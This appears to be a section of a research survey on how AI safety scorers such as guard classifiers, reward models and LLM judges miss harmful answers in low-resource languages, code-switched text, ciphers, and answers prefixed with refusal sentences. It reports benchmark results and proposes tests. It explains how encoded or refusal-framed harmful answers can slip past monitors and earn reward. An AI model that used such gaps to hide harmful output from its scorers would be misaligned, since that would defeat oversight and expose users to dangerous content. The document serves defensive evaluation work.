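Tests of guard classifiers directly measure how many harmful answers they miss. PolyGuardPrompts, the main multilingual test for guards, has 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages, with labels for both prompts and answers. Much of it is translated from the data behind *WildGuard*, with added conversations that were originally multilingual. About 17 percent of the answers, or roughly 284 per language, are harmful.

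Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, compare published results on these answers with those of their own guard. They also list results for many of the same guards on *WildGuard*'s English test set, which is similar in size and in its share of harmful answers. Putting the two side by side gives a rough idea of what each guard loses outside English:

| Guard classifier | F1, English (WildGuard test set) | F1, 17 languages (PolyGuardPrompts) |
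|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4 | 53.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 75.4 | 63.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 77.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.5 | 65.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 77.9 | 74.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 79.5 | 78.1 |

Qwen3Guard, trained for 119 languages, loses very little. WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 lose 12 to 13 points. ShieldGemma loses only 2 points because it already does poorly in English. The comparison is approximate because the two sets don't contain exactly the same conversations and the second includes English.

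Lenin and colleagues at the company Astroware AI built HaloGuard 2.0-Poly-0.8B, a small guard that scores an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. They report an F1 of 83.1 on PolyGuardPrompts, 5.0 points above Qwen3Guard 4B, the best earlier guard in their comparison. These are the developers' own figures, and the test wasn't independent of the training. The guard had an F1 of 64.9 after a first round of training. The developers then used its failures on this benchmark as seeds for new training examples and trained it again, and misses fell from 1,531 to 360. None of the benchmark's conversations were in the original training data, but the guard will probably do less well on a new test set.

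Even so, it was much less reliable in some languages:

| Language | Missed harmful answers (FNR, %) | Flagged harmless answers (FPR, %) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8 | 5.2 | 85.5 |
| Arabic | 7.4 | 6.2 | 82.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 7.5 | 6.0 | 83.1 |
| Thai | 12.0 | 10.0 | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2 | 12.8 | 64.2 |

Out of 284 harmful answers in each language, the guard missed about 13 in English and about 63 in Hindi. This detection gap of 17.6 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Hindi accounts for one-seventeenth of the answers but more than a sixth of all the misses.

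In Hindi, the guard had both more misses and more false alarms, unlike the guards that became more lenient when answers were written as stories. About 45 percent of the roughly 400 Hindi answers it flagged were harmless. Lowering its threshold would catch more harmful Hindi answers but also raise even more false alarms.

The guard is weak in Hindi even though the language has many speakers and the guard's training data covers it. Lenin and colleagues also name Thai as a weakness, but they don't explain either one. The guard has only 0.8 billion parameters, and a larger model might do better, but they haven't tried one.

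*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group's AI Security Lab, reports new measurements of many guards on PolyGuardPrompts. It pools the languages, so it can't show where the misses are, but it gives precision and recall separately. Here recall appears as its complement, the FNR:

| Scorer | FNR (%) | Precision (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.0 | 95.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 42.5 | 96.2 | 72.0 |
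| WildGuard 7B | 35.0 | 41.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 28.7 | 88.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.2 | 61.7 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.9 | 48.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 15.1 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| SingGuard 8B | 12.5 | 79.2 | 83.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 8.8 | 73.4 | 81.4 |

The false-negative rate (FNR) matters more than F1 for safety training, because a harmful answer that the scorer misses is rewarded as if it were safe. Llama Guard 3 has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.1 but misses twice as many harmful answers. YuFeng-XGuard has a lower F1 than the team's own guard but misses fewer harmful answers. Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe nearly halves the number it misses.

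SingGuard 8B's F1 of 83.2 is about the same as HaloGuard's 83.1, but HaloGuard's comparison leaves out SingGuard. The two sets of results differ too much to rank the two guards. WildGuard's F1 on PolyGuardPrompts is 63.5 in one report and 50.5 in the other, and Llama Guard 3's is 65.7 in one and 72.0 in the other. These differences are larger than HaloGuard's claimed lead. The reports evidently used slightly different versions of the data, because harmful answers make up 16.6 percent of one version and, judging from the published rates, about 17.7 percent of the other. *SingGuard* also gives WildGuard only 51.9 on the English test set, where the other report gives 75.4, so its low multilingual score for WildGuard comes mostly from how the team ran the guard rather than from the languages.

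Developers often advertise their guards' multilingual results on prompts, but a guard's score on prompts does not reliably predict its score on answers. *SingGuard* reports that WildGuard gets an F1 of 76.9 on the PolyGuardPrompts prompts and 50.5 on the answers. Its recall is almost the same on both, at 64 and 65 percent, but its false positive rate works out at about 2 percent on prompts and 20 percent on answers, which accounts for the difference in F1. GuardReasoner-VL 7B misses more harm in answers, with a recall of 69.6 percent compared with 82.9 percent on prompts. On a second benchmark, RTP-LX, which consists mainly of toxic remarks, GPT-5.1 caught 45 percent of harmful prompts and 93 percent of harmful answers.

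### Why models refuse less in some languages

A scorer can miss harm in a Swahili answer for several reasons. The scorer may be weak in general, the answer may be hard to judge in any language, Swahili may be hard for every scorer, or the answer may have become unclear in translation. A miss rate combines all of these. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for separating such causes, but applies it to chat models' own refusals, not to guard classifiers or reward models.

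The researchers tested 61 configurations of chat models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. A configuration is a model with particular sampling settings, which control how random its output is. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), and the researchers counted grades of 4 and 5 as safe.

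The analysis uses item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the pupils and the prompts are the questions. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ × [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

where σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The first pair of terms describes the model. θ is its general safety, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in this language. The other three describe the difficulty. β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how hard the language is overall, and τ is any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language. The multiplier α is larger for prompts that separate safer models from less safe ones more sharply. In English,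 δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition.

Suppose a model has θ = 2, a prompt has β = 0.5, and α is 1. The model refuses safely in English with probability σ(1.5), or 82 percent. If Swahili adds γ = 0.3, the probability falls to 77 percent for an ordinary prompt of the same difficulty. If this prompt also has τ = 0.7 in Swahili, it falls to 62 percent. A plain failure rate would show only the total fall from 82 to 62 percent, without separating the effects of γ and τ.

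The data alone aren't always enough to separate γ from τ. If every prompt is harder in Swahili, the cause may be the language itself or a separate problem with each prompt. To address this, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that pulls most values of τ toward zero but lets a few be large. The estimates were stable when they split the data in half, with a correlation of 0.90 for τ.

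Contrary to the usual expectation, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all the Grok and DeepSeek ones. Grok models failed on 22.0 percent of responses in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Misunderstood prompts explained little of this, since only 2.2 percent of the Grok responses checked showed incomprehension. On XSafety, a different dataset, 22 of 53 configurations also failed most often in English. Still, the share of prompts that were harder than in English was highest in the two languages with the least text, at 44 percent in Javanese and 34 percent in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27 percent in the others.

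These results don't carry over to scorers. A chat model may refuse less in English because it is more capable or more eager to help in that language, and neither reason applies to a classifier that only labels text. The same method would work for scorers if "correct verdict" replaced "safe" in the formula and harmful answers replaced the prompts. It could then show whether a guard is weak in Hindi generally or only on certain answers.

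The study does contain one scorer, the GPT-5.2 judge. Two of the researchers checked it on 300 responses, 30 in each language, and agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdict 93 to 97 percent of the time. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the checkers read Google translations for the other languages. Because most responses in the study were safe, high overall agreement is weak evidence of how many harmful answers the judge missed in Swahili or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with judges from the Claude and Gemini families on another 9,450 responses. The judges disagreed on 17.7 percent of the cases with the 100 largest values of τ and on 9.8 percent of the rest. LLM judges therefore seem somewhat less reliable on the prompts that cause chat models trouble in a particular language.

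### Errors in the translations

All of this evidence depends on translated text, and translation errors bias the tests in different directions. For a guard, a bad translation can make the measured gap too large. If a translator garbles a dangerous procedure until nobody could follow it, the answer is no longer harmful, but it keeps the "harmful" label from the English original. A guard that correctly passes the answer is then marked as having missed harm. In the Basque and Swahili pairs, bad translation has the opposite effect, because it makes a scorer more likely to prefer a fluent refusal to the harmful answer.

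In a study by Zhang and colleagues, native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated MultiJail prompts. They found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems, 11 percent in all, although MultiJail's creators say native speakers did the translations. One translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, though bad translations accounted for some of the most extreme cases.

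Translation errors may degrade answers more than prompts. A clumsily translated prompt usually still conveys what the user wants, but a single error in a quantity or in the order of steps can make an answer's operational detail useless.

HaloGuard missed about 50 more harmful answers in Hindi than in English. Translation errors could explain all of these extra misses only if they had made about 18 percent of the 284 harmful Hindi answers harmless. That isn't impossible, but it would not explain why the guard also flagged nearly three times as many harmless answers in Hindi as in English. Some of the gap probably comes from the guard itself. Native speakers could settle the question in a day or two by relabeling the 284 answers.

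Gureja and colleagues tested how translation quality affects reward models by translating their benchmark a second time with NLLB, an open model from Meta that produces worse translations than Google. The reward models were 1 to 3 points more accurate on Google's version. Accuracy on safety pairs fell by less than 6 points on average, so translation quality could account for a good part of the loss. The researchers did not try human translations, which might reduce the loss further.

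They also asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose the better answer in a sample of pairs. At first, their choices matched the original labels 80 to 87 percent of the time. Most disagreements were on safety pairs where the annotator chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers treated these as annotation errors and discussed them with the annotators. After this and further filtering, agreement rose to between 94 and 98 percent. The translations had mostly preserved which answer was better, but the first round shows that people don't automatically apply a safety standard when choosing between two answers.

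Even with perfect translations, these tests would differ from training, where a policy writes its own Swahili, with its own mistakes, instead of translating finished English answers. Son and colleagues found that scorers were better at rejecting wrong mathematics solutions in low-resource languages, and they attribute this to the model that wrote the solutions making less convincing errors in those languages. Similarly, a policy that is weak in a language might write harmful answers that are easy to reject or too confused to be useful. That protection would disappear as policies improve in these languages.

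### Mixed languages and languages with very little text

Many bilingual people switch languages within a conversation or a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A harmful answer that does this could be harder to recognize than the same answer in either language alone. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which chat models became less safe when prompts mixed languages, but that work concerns how models respond to requests, not how scorers rate answers. The safety pairs in M-RewardBench and MM-Eval are each in a single language. Lenin and colleagues say that each of HaloGuard's training examples is also in a single language, so the guard covers mixed text only partly. They continue to test the guard with attacks, including a category for harmful content that switches into another language, but they report no success rates for that category.

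MM-Eval includes one test of mixed-language text, though the test is not about harm. Scorers have to prefer an answer to a copy in which GPT-4o has inserted words from other languages. Accuracy ranged from 54 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, little better than guessing, to 98 percent for an open judge based on Llama 3.1 70B. A change of language in the middle of an answer evidently has little effect on how some scorers rate it. The test does not show whether they still interpret such an answer correctly.

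There is even less evidence about harm in languages with very little text. PolyGuardPrompts includes none of these languages, and those with the least text in MM-Eval's safety pairs are Basque, Galician and Swahili. Son and colleagues tested scorers in 122 languages, but on a harmless task built from human-translated reading-comprehension exercises. The good answer is an intact exercise, and the bad one combines a passage, question and answer choices from different exercises, a difference that is obvious to anyone who can read the language.

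For each scorer, the researchers measured the gap between the average scores of good and bad exercises in each language, divided each gap by the largest one, and averaged the results to get an index. A scorer with gaps of 4, 3 and 2 points in three languages would have an index of (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.75. One with equal gaps in every language would get 1. Judges built on proprietary models scored around 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models rarely scored above 0.6. The less text there was in a language, the lower the scores for good exercises and the higher the scores for bad ones.

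The written comments of one open judge, Prometheus 2 8x7B, show how this happens. It gave an intact Malayalam exercise about early humans 1 out of 5, and its comments described a question about a device's battery life. It gave a scrambled Amharic exercise about courier companies 5 out of 5, and its comments praised a passage about library services. It had graded both exercises correctly in English. A judge that makes up the text it is grading can't be expected to detect a dangerous instruction in it, and the score doesn't show that the judge misread the answer.

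## Do scorers miss harm that is encoded?

A scorer that misjudges a harmful story can at least read it. The harmful method is in ordinary English, so better grading instructions may be enough for the scorer to find it. If the answer is in a cipher, the scorer has to decode it first, and no grading instructions will help if it can't. Low-resource languages pose a similar problem (one judge in MM-Eval made up the text it was grading), but they have speakers and at least some text to learn from, whereas a cipher can be new and readable only by the policy and its user.

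Encoded operational detail is as dangerous as the plain version, because anyone with the key or a short program can restore the text. The encoded text may be in the request, in the policy's reasoning or in its answer, and each case needs to be tested separately. Encoded answers matter most for safety training, but researchers have tested them least.

### When the policy can write a code that the scorer can't read

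There are four possible combinations:

| | Scorer can read the code | Scorer can't read the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can write the code** | The scorer can judge the content, with its usual errors | Harmful and harmless answers look alike to the scorer |
| **Policy can't write the code** | The scorer can see that the answer is garbled | The answer is useless, but the scorer may still reward it |

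The top-right case is dangerous because the user gets a working answer and the score contains no information about whether it is harmful. In the bottom-right case, the worst outcome is a policy that learns to write gibberish.

Whether a model and the scorer used to train it can each read an encoded answer depends on the code and on both models. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models from 2024 to decode nine ciphers, and scored the results from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the original text. On one simple substitution cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99, GPT-4o 0.96, GPT-4o-mini 0.66, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.19 and Mistral Large 0.07. On the five hardest ciphers, no model scored above 0.12. Newer models would surely do better, but the differences matter because a developer could easily have trained a model like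 GPT-4o with a scorer like GPT-4o-mini.

A cipher can hide harm from a scorer only if the policy can write in it and the scorer can't read it, and model size seems to affect both. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) compared how well models of different sizes answered test questions in plain text and in a cipher they had learned. The gap in accuracy shrank as the models grew, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reasoned poorly in cipher. Guard classifiers are often that small or smaller, while the policies they score can be many times larger. Large models have limits too. The researchers dropped two stronger ciphers because even a 70-billion-parameter model, after training, couldn't write harmful answers in them.

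### One guard, before and after decoding

When a user asks a model only to decode a message, Maskey and colleagues judge a refusal by whether the message is a harmful question or a harmful answer. They count refusing to decode a question as over-refusal, because returning the question gives nobody any dangerous information. They count refusing to decode an answer as a success, because decoding it would put the harmful answer into plain text.

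They had GPT-4o decode harmless texts, harmful requests and harmful answers, and added Llama Guard either before the model, where it saw the encoded input, or after it, where it saw the decoded output. The figures are the percentage of texts that came back exactly right, averaged over the four easiest ciphers:

| Set-up | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48 | 42 | 47 |
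| Llama Guard on the encoded input | 48 | 41 | 48 |
| Llama Guard on the decoded output | 49 | 5 | 12 |

The guard made almost no difference on encoded text, but on decoded text it blocked most of the harmful material and let the harmless texts through. Since the guard and the test material were the same in both cases, this is good evidence that the guard failed on encoded text because it could not decode it. When a policy encodes its answer, its scorer is in the same position as the guard in the middle row.

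The experiment is weaker evidence of how well the guard judges text it can read. The "harmful answers" are mostly short opening lines that agree to a request and give little operational detail. The guard also blocked decoded questions even more often than decoded answers, so it may have been reacting to the topic.

### Guards scoring replies to encoded requests

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard classifiers on 5,000 examples in English and Chinese, each with a request, a reasoning trace and a final answer. Four reasoning models, two of them edited to suppress refusals, wrote the replies. Three other language models labeled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote. Encoding the request lowered the guards' scores more than any of the nine other kinds of attack in the benchmark.

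In this part of *TRACE*, the requests are encoded. The four models wrote the traces and answers, and the paper doesn't report how many of those were also encoded. The table gives F1 for some of the guards on all replies and on replies to encoded requests. The last row, calculated from the share of items labeled unsafe, gives the F1 a guard would get by flagging everything.

| Guard classifier | Traces, all | Traces, encoded requests | Answers, all | Answers, encoded requests |
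|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 84.3 | 38.9 | 86.1 | 35.2 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 82.6 | 15.3 | 84.2 | 29.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.6 | 3.7 | 81.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 75.7 | 3.7 | 83.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 72.0 | 0.0 | 83.1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 71.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 18.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 59.6 | 22.7 | 69.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 63.7 | 54.7 | 63.4 | 41.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 40.1 |
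| *Flagging everything* | *63* | *55.5* | *62* | *40.1* |

An F1 of zero means that the two smaller Qwen3Guard models correctly flagged none of the unsafe traces, of which there were 104, judging from the published scores. The Qwen Team's first reward gave a policy the full score if Qwen3Guard labeled both its reasoning and its answer safe. Such a reward would have treated nearly all of these traces as safe.

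The best scores are no more encouraging, because none of the 18 guards did better on traces than a guard that flags everything, and only two did better on answers, by at most about 2 points. The scores of ShieldGemma and its 2-billion-parameter version match those of a guard that flags everything to two decimal places. Wu, Chen and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 2 beat PolyGuard 8B by 39 points on traces, but Llama Guard 2 still did slightly worse than flagging everything.

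The labels are also questionable. The same arithmetic suggests that the encoded part has about 271 sets and that the three labeling models marked only 84 of the requests unsafe, although the attack prompts come from a collection of harmful ones. The models probably failed to decode many of the requests. If they also missed harm in the replies, the guards may have missed more than the scores show, and some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. People relabeled 1,000 randomly chosen sets and agreed well with the models (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84). But a sample of that size would include only about 54 sets with encoded requests, too few to show whether the labels on encoded sets are reliable.

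Why the guards failed is also unclear. Each guard received the request with the trace or answer. If the replies were mostly in plain text, the guards must have depended on the request to recognize harm in them. If the replies were encoded, the guards may have been unable to read them. Rescoring the same replies with the requests decoded would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Monitors that look for ciphers

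*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tests whether monitors can catch harmful requests written in cipher, using a benchmark called CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness). Some developers let customers train a model further on their own data, and a malicious customer could use this service to teach the model to answer harmful requests in cipher. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 70B in this way with seven ciphers, then measured how often four monitors caught the encoded requests. They deciphered the models' answers before grading them for harm.

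Five of the ciphers replace characters and produce text that looks scrambled. The other two hide a message inside ordinary-looking text. The percentages of harmful requests caught were:

| Monitor | Five scrambling ciphers | First hiding cipher | Second hiding cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet, with instructions | 100 | 45.8 | 80.7 |
| The trained model, judging the request itself | 99.7–99.9 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
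| Probe | 96.8–100 | 100 | 99.3 |

Claude Sonnet appears to be a perfect monitor only when the text looks strange. It was instructed to watch for hidden messages and to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and it had no training in these ciphers. It very likely flagged the scrambled requests because they were scrambled, not because it had decoded them. The model trained on the ciphers did better on the hidden messages, but a developer can't rely on it because the customer who supplied its training data could also train it to approve them.

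The probe is a small linear classifier that estimates the probability that a request is harmful from the model's internal activations at the request's last token, instead of from its text. The model has to decode the request to answer it, so those activations should carry some trace of the meaning even if the text looks innocent. The probe caught an average of 99.4 percent of harmful requests across the seven ciphers, four of which were in its training. Of the three it hadn't seen, it caught 99.5 percent on a cipher from a new family, 99.3 percent on the second hiding cipher and 96.8 percent on a close variant of two scrambling ciphers from its training.

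A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to its training greatly improved its accuracy, and adding more families brought smaller gains. The researchers conclude that the probe learns a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the cipher.

A simpler explanation fits the same results. Every cipher example in the benchmark is harmful, and every harmless example is in plain text, so a probe could learn to recognize harm in plain text and, separately, to flag anything in cipher. Its accuracy on ciphers would then jump as soon as its training data included the first cipher family. Testing the probe on harmless requests in cipher would check this. The researchers had suitable material, because they had used harmless prompts to teach the model each cipher, but they left the harmless use of these models out of the benchmark. Its false positive rates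 therefore don't measure how often probes flag harmless encoded text.

The researchers offer some evidence that the probe's direction in activation space is related to harm. When they pushed the model's activations along it, the model answered a plain-text hacking request that it normally refused, while its answer to an innocent request changed little. But in the published examples, strong pushes either way along the direction weakened the refusal. If the direction represented harm, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects, so they may just have disrupted the model. The researchers also didn't test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

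### What label should an unreadable answer get?

An encoded answer should get the same label as its decoded text. A scorer that can't decode the answer has to label it some other way, and the method it uses affects what the policy can gain by encoding its answers.

Most guards flag an answer only when they detect something harmful in it, so they in effect treat unreadable text as safe. If the reward is based on the unsafe probability, an encoded harmful answer can get as high a reward as a good refusal. TARS takes its safety reward from the Moderation API. If the API treats encoded answers as it treated the encoded requests in CIFR, TARS would probably give such an answer a reward at or near 1.

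OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies the safety score by the helpfulness score. This should offer some protection against encoded harm, since a helpfulness scorer that can't decode an answer is unlikely to rate it highly. The protection fails if the helpfulness scorer can decode the answer but the safety scorer can't, which could happen when a large LLM judge scores helpfulness and a small guard model scores safety.

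Treating all unreadable text as unsafe removes that incentive, but it also penalizes harmless encoded answers, such as puzzles, file data converted to text, or a cipher exercise for a class. Maskey and colleagues tried a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. On one simple cipher, the filter blocked harmless and harmful text about equally. The share of harmless texts that GPT-4o decoded exactly fell from 90 to 10 percent, and the share of harmful requests fell from 76 to 6 percent. On another cipher, the filter blocked almost nothing.

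A test that includes only harmful text can't reveal this cost. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show how misleading such tests can be. They gave four small chat models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then with letters replaced by lookalike characters, inside a prompt that announced the encoding. The percentages refused were:

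| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

Llama refuses encoded requests regardless of whether they are harmful, so it looks like the safest of the four models when only the harmful ones are counted. These figures are for chat models refusing requests, not scorers labeling answers, but a guard is easy to misjudge in the same way, since one that flagged every encoded answer would have a false negative rate of zero.

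Zhang, Xu and colleagues also separate models that can't read a request from models that can read it but don't act on its content. All four models could decode the lookalike characters at least 88 percent of the time, so an inability to read them didn't cause Llama's blanket refusal. With a second encoding, Mistral refused everything and couldn't decode any of it. As a control, the researchers also put plain text inside the prompt that announces an encoding. For two of the four models, that prompt did more than the altered characters to erase the difference between harmful and harmless requests. A scorer might also react to the announcement of an encoding, so a test of scorers should check separately whether they can decode the text and whether they react to signs of encoding.

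A third option is a separate "unreadable" label. A developer could then decode the answer with a tool and score it again, or leave it out of training. If the encoding is unknown, a reasonable compromise is to treat unreadable answers to harmful requests as unsafe, because there is seldom a good reason to encode such an answer. TARS and SARA already handle harmful and harmless requests differently, so the rule would be easy to add to them. The rule would still miss harmful answers to requests that look harmless.

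### Preference-trained reward models

There seems to be no published test of how a preference-trained reward model scores harmful answers written in cipher. The closest is in *reWordBench*, where Wu and colleagues applied two simple ciphers to the prompt but left both answers in plain text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same benchmark and describes the same setup. A reward model could rank the two answers correctly without decoding the prompt, since it can often recognize a refusal or a harmful answer without the question. *reWordBench* also swaps letters for lookalikes to imitate scanning errors, but its overall accuracy figures for safety questions don't isolate the effect of this change.

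The result of such a test is hard to predict. A reward model gives every text a score and cannot mark one as unreadable. Its training pairs probably contain few answers in cipher, so the score could be almost anything. The preference for fluent text that may have helped reward models in MM-Eval would favor safety here, because a plain refusal is more fluent than a scrambled answer, but it wouldn't help with a cipher that hides its message in fluent text. An easy first test would be to encode only the harmful answers in RewardBench's safety pairs and count how often they outscore the refusals. Encoding the helpful answers to harmless requests as well would show whether the scores depended on the answers' content or the reward model just marked down all encoded text.

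## Why does recognition fail when only the form changes?

A scorer that flags a harmful answer in one form and passes it in another could fail for at least four reasons. It may not understand the text, or it may understand it but base its verdict on vocabulary and tone. It may judge the request and give the answer little weight. Or it may recognize the harmful content but apply a more lenient standard to that form. One scorer can have several of these faults, and they need different fixes. More training in Hindi, for example, won't help a scorer that mostly ignores the answer.

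### One request, four answers

Suppose a user openly asks for a dangerous method, and the policy writes four answers. One is a refusal and one gives plain instructions. The other two are stories with the same plot, vocabulary and tone, but only one of them contains a usable method. The table shows invented unsafe probabilities that a guard might give if each explanation were true:

| Explanation | Refusal | Plain instructions | Story with method | Story without method |
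|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct scoring* | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Doesn't understand the stories | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Relies on vocabulary and tone | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Judges the request | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Is lenient toward fiction | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, three of the four faults produce the same error, a missed harmful story, so the miss rate on stories can't distinguish them. Comparing the two stories' scores is more informative. A guard that is lenient toward fiction still gives a higher score to the story that contains the method, unless it is so lenient that it passes all fiction. The other three faults give both stories the same score.

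A guard that scores the request rather than the answer flags the harmful story here only because the request was openly harmful. If the same four answers followed an innocent-looking request, the guard might score them all at 0.10 and miss both harmful ones. Changing the request while keeping the answers the same exposes this fault.

To tell poor understanding from reliance on wording, a tester can ask an LLM judge to list the steps the story describes. If the judge lists them correctly but still passes the story, understanding isn't the problem. For a guard that only outputs a label, the tester can remove the method from the story and add alarming but harmless words. A guard that relies on vocabulary should then be more likely to label the story harmful.

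### Text that the scorer doesn't understand

If a model fails because it can't understand the text, putting the same content into a readable form should correct the verdict. This happened with ciphers. Llama Guard blocked almost none of the harmful texts before decoding and most of them after. Poor understanding could also plausibly explain why HaloGuard's misses and false alarms both rose in Hindi.

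An inability to read the text is a weaker explanation for failures on English stories. In *Know Thy Judge*, the HarmBench classifier flagged far more of the harmful stories than of the harmless ones, so it was extracting a good deal of information from the text. The results in *Style Over Substance* are even harder to explain this way. New grading instructions prevented most of the errors that GPT-4o-mini made after the refusal and hypothetical opening, and instructions can only change how a model uses text it can already read.

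### Vocabulary, tone and refusals

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a model may base its decisions entirely on one predictive feature, even if that feature is an accident of the dataset.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that refusals are almost never labeled harmful in two datasets used to train guards. WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, has 21,286 answers to harmful requests, including 10,651 refusals, none of which is labeled harmful. In GR-Train, the dataset behind the GuardReasoner guards, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. This is probably because developers often get safe answers from models with safety training, which refuse, and harmful answers from models without it, which comply. A guard can therefore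 classify nearly every refusal in its training data correctly by treating the language of refusal as proof of safety.

To test for this, the researchers put a short refusal sentence in front of 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set. They tried three refusal sentences and, as a control, three ordinary ones, including an unrelated fact. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for which at least one sentence changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless:

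| Guard classifier | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard initially flagged only 67.4 percent of these answers, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. This probably also explains why refusal-like text misled it so much more than story form did in *Know Thy Judge*. The Nemotron guards were barely affected. Their training dataset, Aegis 2.0, includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which explain the danger or redirect the user instead of simply refusing. The guards differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data caused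 the difference. Training the same guard separately on each kind of data would test this.

The guards' verdicts depended on more than which words appeared. A fragment of a refusal changed 4.6 percent of WildGuard's verdicts, a complete refusal changed 21.4 percent, and a refusal with an apology changed 37.7 percent. A fragment that shared words with the refusal but didn't refuse anything changed none. WildGuard seems to have detected that the sentence expressed a refusal and given that too much weight.

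Feng and colleagues then searched each guard, without changing its parameters, for the attention heads and neurons (two kinds of internal component) that the error depended on. Switching off 0.7 to 8.6 percent of these components in seven guards reduced the average failure rate from 16.4 to 3.4 percent. This also helped when the refusal came in the middle or at the end of an answer, although the search had used only refusals at the beginning. The guards still recognized genuine refusals about as well as before, so the shortcut is at least partly separate from that ability.

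Some of this improvement came from guards becoming stricter in general. After the change, Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77 percent of unaltered harmful answers, up from 64 percent, but its F1 fell slightly, so its precision must have dropped from about 70 to 56 percent. The researchers used the same three refusal sentences in the search and the test, so it is unclear how well the change works against other wordings.

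The closest evidence on reward models comes from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 answer pairs, some of them from WildGuardMix. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the models' internal activity into 16,384 features that people can try to interpret, and looked for those that differed most between preferred and rejected answers. Some of these features correspond to refusals, and the top-ranked one corresponds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes.

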